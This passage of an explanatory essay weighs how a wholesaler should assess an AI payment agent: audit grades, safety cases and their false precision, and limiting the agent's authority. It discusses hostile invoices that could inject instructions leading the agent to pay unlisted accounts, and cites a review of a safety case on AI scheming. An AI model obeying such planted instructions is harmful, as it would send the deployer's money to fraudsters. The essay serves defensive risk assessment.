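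The model itself contains such a mismatch. An audit graded 1, 2, 3 has its lowest number on shared components, where the catch rate is 50.9%, although its grades make it look weakest on control of the auditor, where the chance of reporting is 60%. The table shows another mismatch, in which the internal team, with an overall grade of 1, does better than the high-risk minimum, with a grade of 2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the scales have to provide comparable levels and that no theorem guarantees them. They keep the minimum because it identifies the weakest part of an audit and because averaging does worse. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated the worst-case result in 92.2% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the minimum. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% of cases but understated it more often than the minimum did. These comparisons rely on the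 same invented parameters.

They also require auditors to publish all three grades with the overall one, and this is probably the best answer. A wholesaler that sees "3, 3, 1" knows to ask for better records, while one that sees only "grade 1" might hire a different auditor and get no benefit.

### Assurance cases and false precision

An *assurance case* sets out the whole argument for a claim instead of reducing it to a grade. Its writer breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each, and records the doubts that could defeat any step. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a *safety case*.

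Barrett and colleagues work through a fragment claiming that a developer could notice a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer has to detect the attack, revise its safety case and carry out an emergency shutdown. Even if each step is fast enough, the claim follows only if no time passes between the steps. Writing down that condition lets a reviewer challenge it. The equivalent condition in the wholesaler's case is that the spare copy the security firm tested was identical to the agent in service, which a summary of the audit could easily omit.

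Putting a number on the whole argument is harder. The fragment has seven parts that must all be true, so even if the parts were independent, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With lower, invented figures, one way of combining them gave 20% confidence and a more cautious way gave zero.

Many specialists think such numbers are falsely precise. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some of these methods can produce implausible results. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method used in the fragment, say its absolute values mean little and recommend it only for comparing arguments. Sion and April refuse to give a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis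 for combining such different kinds of evidence.

The complaint also applies to the wholesaler's figures. Two managers who initially put the chance of a fault at 10% and 40% would put it at 5.5% and 26% after the same clean audit. *Certus* (2025) proposes that people express their confidence in words such as "high" or "very low", which software then combines as overlapping ranges. Words avoid false precision, but two managers may mean different things by "high", and neither can easily weigh the word against €2 million.

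Numbers are still useful for finding out which assumptions affect the decision. The wholesaler does not need to know whether the chance of a fault is 7.5% or 11.6% if it would do the same thing either way.

### Accept, narrow the authority, or refuse

Suppose that using the agent with full authority saves the wholesaler €260,000 a year after the provider's fee. The wholesaler could instead limit the agent's authority in a way the provider cannot undo. Each morning, it would put no more than €300,000 into the agent's bank account, which has no overdraft, and its staff would pay the larger invoices themselves. This would reduce the annual saving to €200,000. If the evening check caught the first forbidden payment and someone froze the account, the wholesaler could lose at most one day's balance.

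| Chance of a fault | Expected gain with full authority | Expected gain with narrower authority |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | €111,000 | €178,000 |
| 11.6% | €27,000 | €165,000 |
| 20% | −€140,000 | €140,000 |

Narrower authority is better in every row, so the argument about common-cause misses no longer affects the choice. The last row may be the most realistic, because the provider's engineers change the prompt most weeks and each change invalidates the security firm's result. The wholesaler cannot spend €40,000 on a new test every week, so it should choose an arrangement it could tolerate without a valid audit.

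The figures still depend on the evening check. If it failed for a second day, the possible loss would double. The wholesaler should occasionally plant a false entry to test whether someone responds. The chosen limits follow the principles of least privilege, which means giving an agent no more power than its task needs, and interruptibility, both listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

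Full acceptance would suit a claim the deployer can settle, or a loss it could easily absorb. The deployer should refuse if a single failure could do damage it cannot absorb or reverse, and nothing outside the agent would prevent that failure. For instance, if the agent could send suppliers' personal data to strangers, a small bank balance would not help, and the suppliers would suffer most of the harm.

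*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that for a safety-critical system, someone should assess, communicate and accept the risk from each remaining doubt. It adds that nobody can accept that risk while the case contains doubts that the developer has done nothing to mitigate. The wholesaler cannot rule out a hostile invoice that works, but it has limited what such an invoice could cost. It records the decision on its worksheet:

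| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept with narrower authority. |
| Limits | No more than €300,000 a day in the agent's account; staff pay the larger invoices. |
| Doubts accepted | Hostile invoices that nobody has tried; a version that the provider has declared but nobody outside has checked; the provider's own test results, which the wholesaler has not seen. |
| Accepted by | The finance director, by name. |
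| Expiry | Six months after signature. |
| Freeze the account | After any payment to an account off the list, or an evening when nobody can complete the check. |
| Halve the daily balance until a new test | After a change to the model, tools or PDF reader, or news that the agent obeyed a hostile invoice at another customer. |
| Review within a week | After a missing or contradictory version statement, an unexplained difference between the log and the bank statement, or a refusal to allow another test. |
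| Review before going ahead | Any plan to raise the limits or give the agent a new task. |

A prompt change does not halve the balance, because prompts change most weeks and the limits already assume a 20% chance of a fault. After each change, the wholesaler sends a few hostile invoices through its real mailbox that request payment to an unlisted account it owns.

The finance director should understand the decision well enough to defend it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that companies now produce safety documents quickly, often with AI, without anyone understanding the argument. Under their method, the person responsible must show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They must also list what they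 don't understand. The researchers tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tested whether the questions identify people who understand too little.

A good question for the wholesaler is how the expected loss would change if the provider added a tool that opens web links. A director who answers that it would not change, because the agent passed its audit, should not sign. Some questions will have no answer because, as the same paper notes, AI developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model inside a product.

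The acceptance needs an expiry date even if none of the listed events occurs. Fraudsters can develop new methods while the agent stays the same, and the wholesaler may not hear about every change the provider makes. If nobody has renewed the acceptance after six months, the wholesaler stops putting money into the agent's account.
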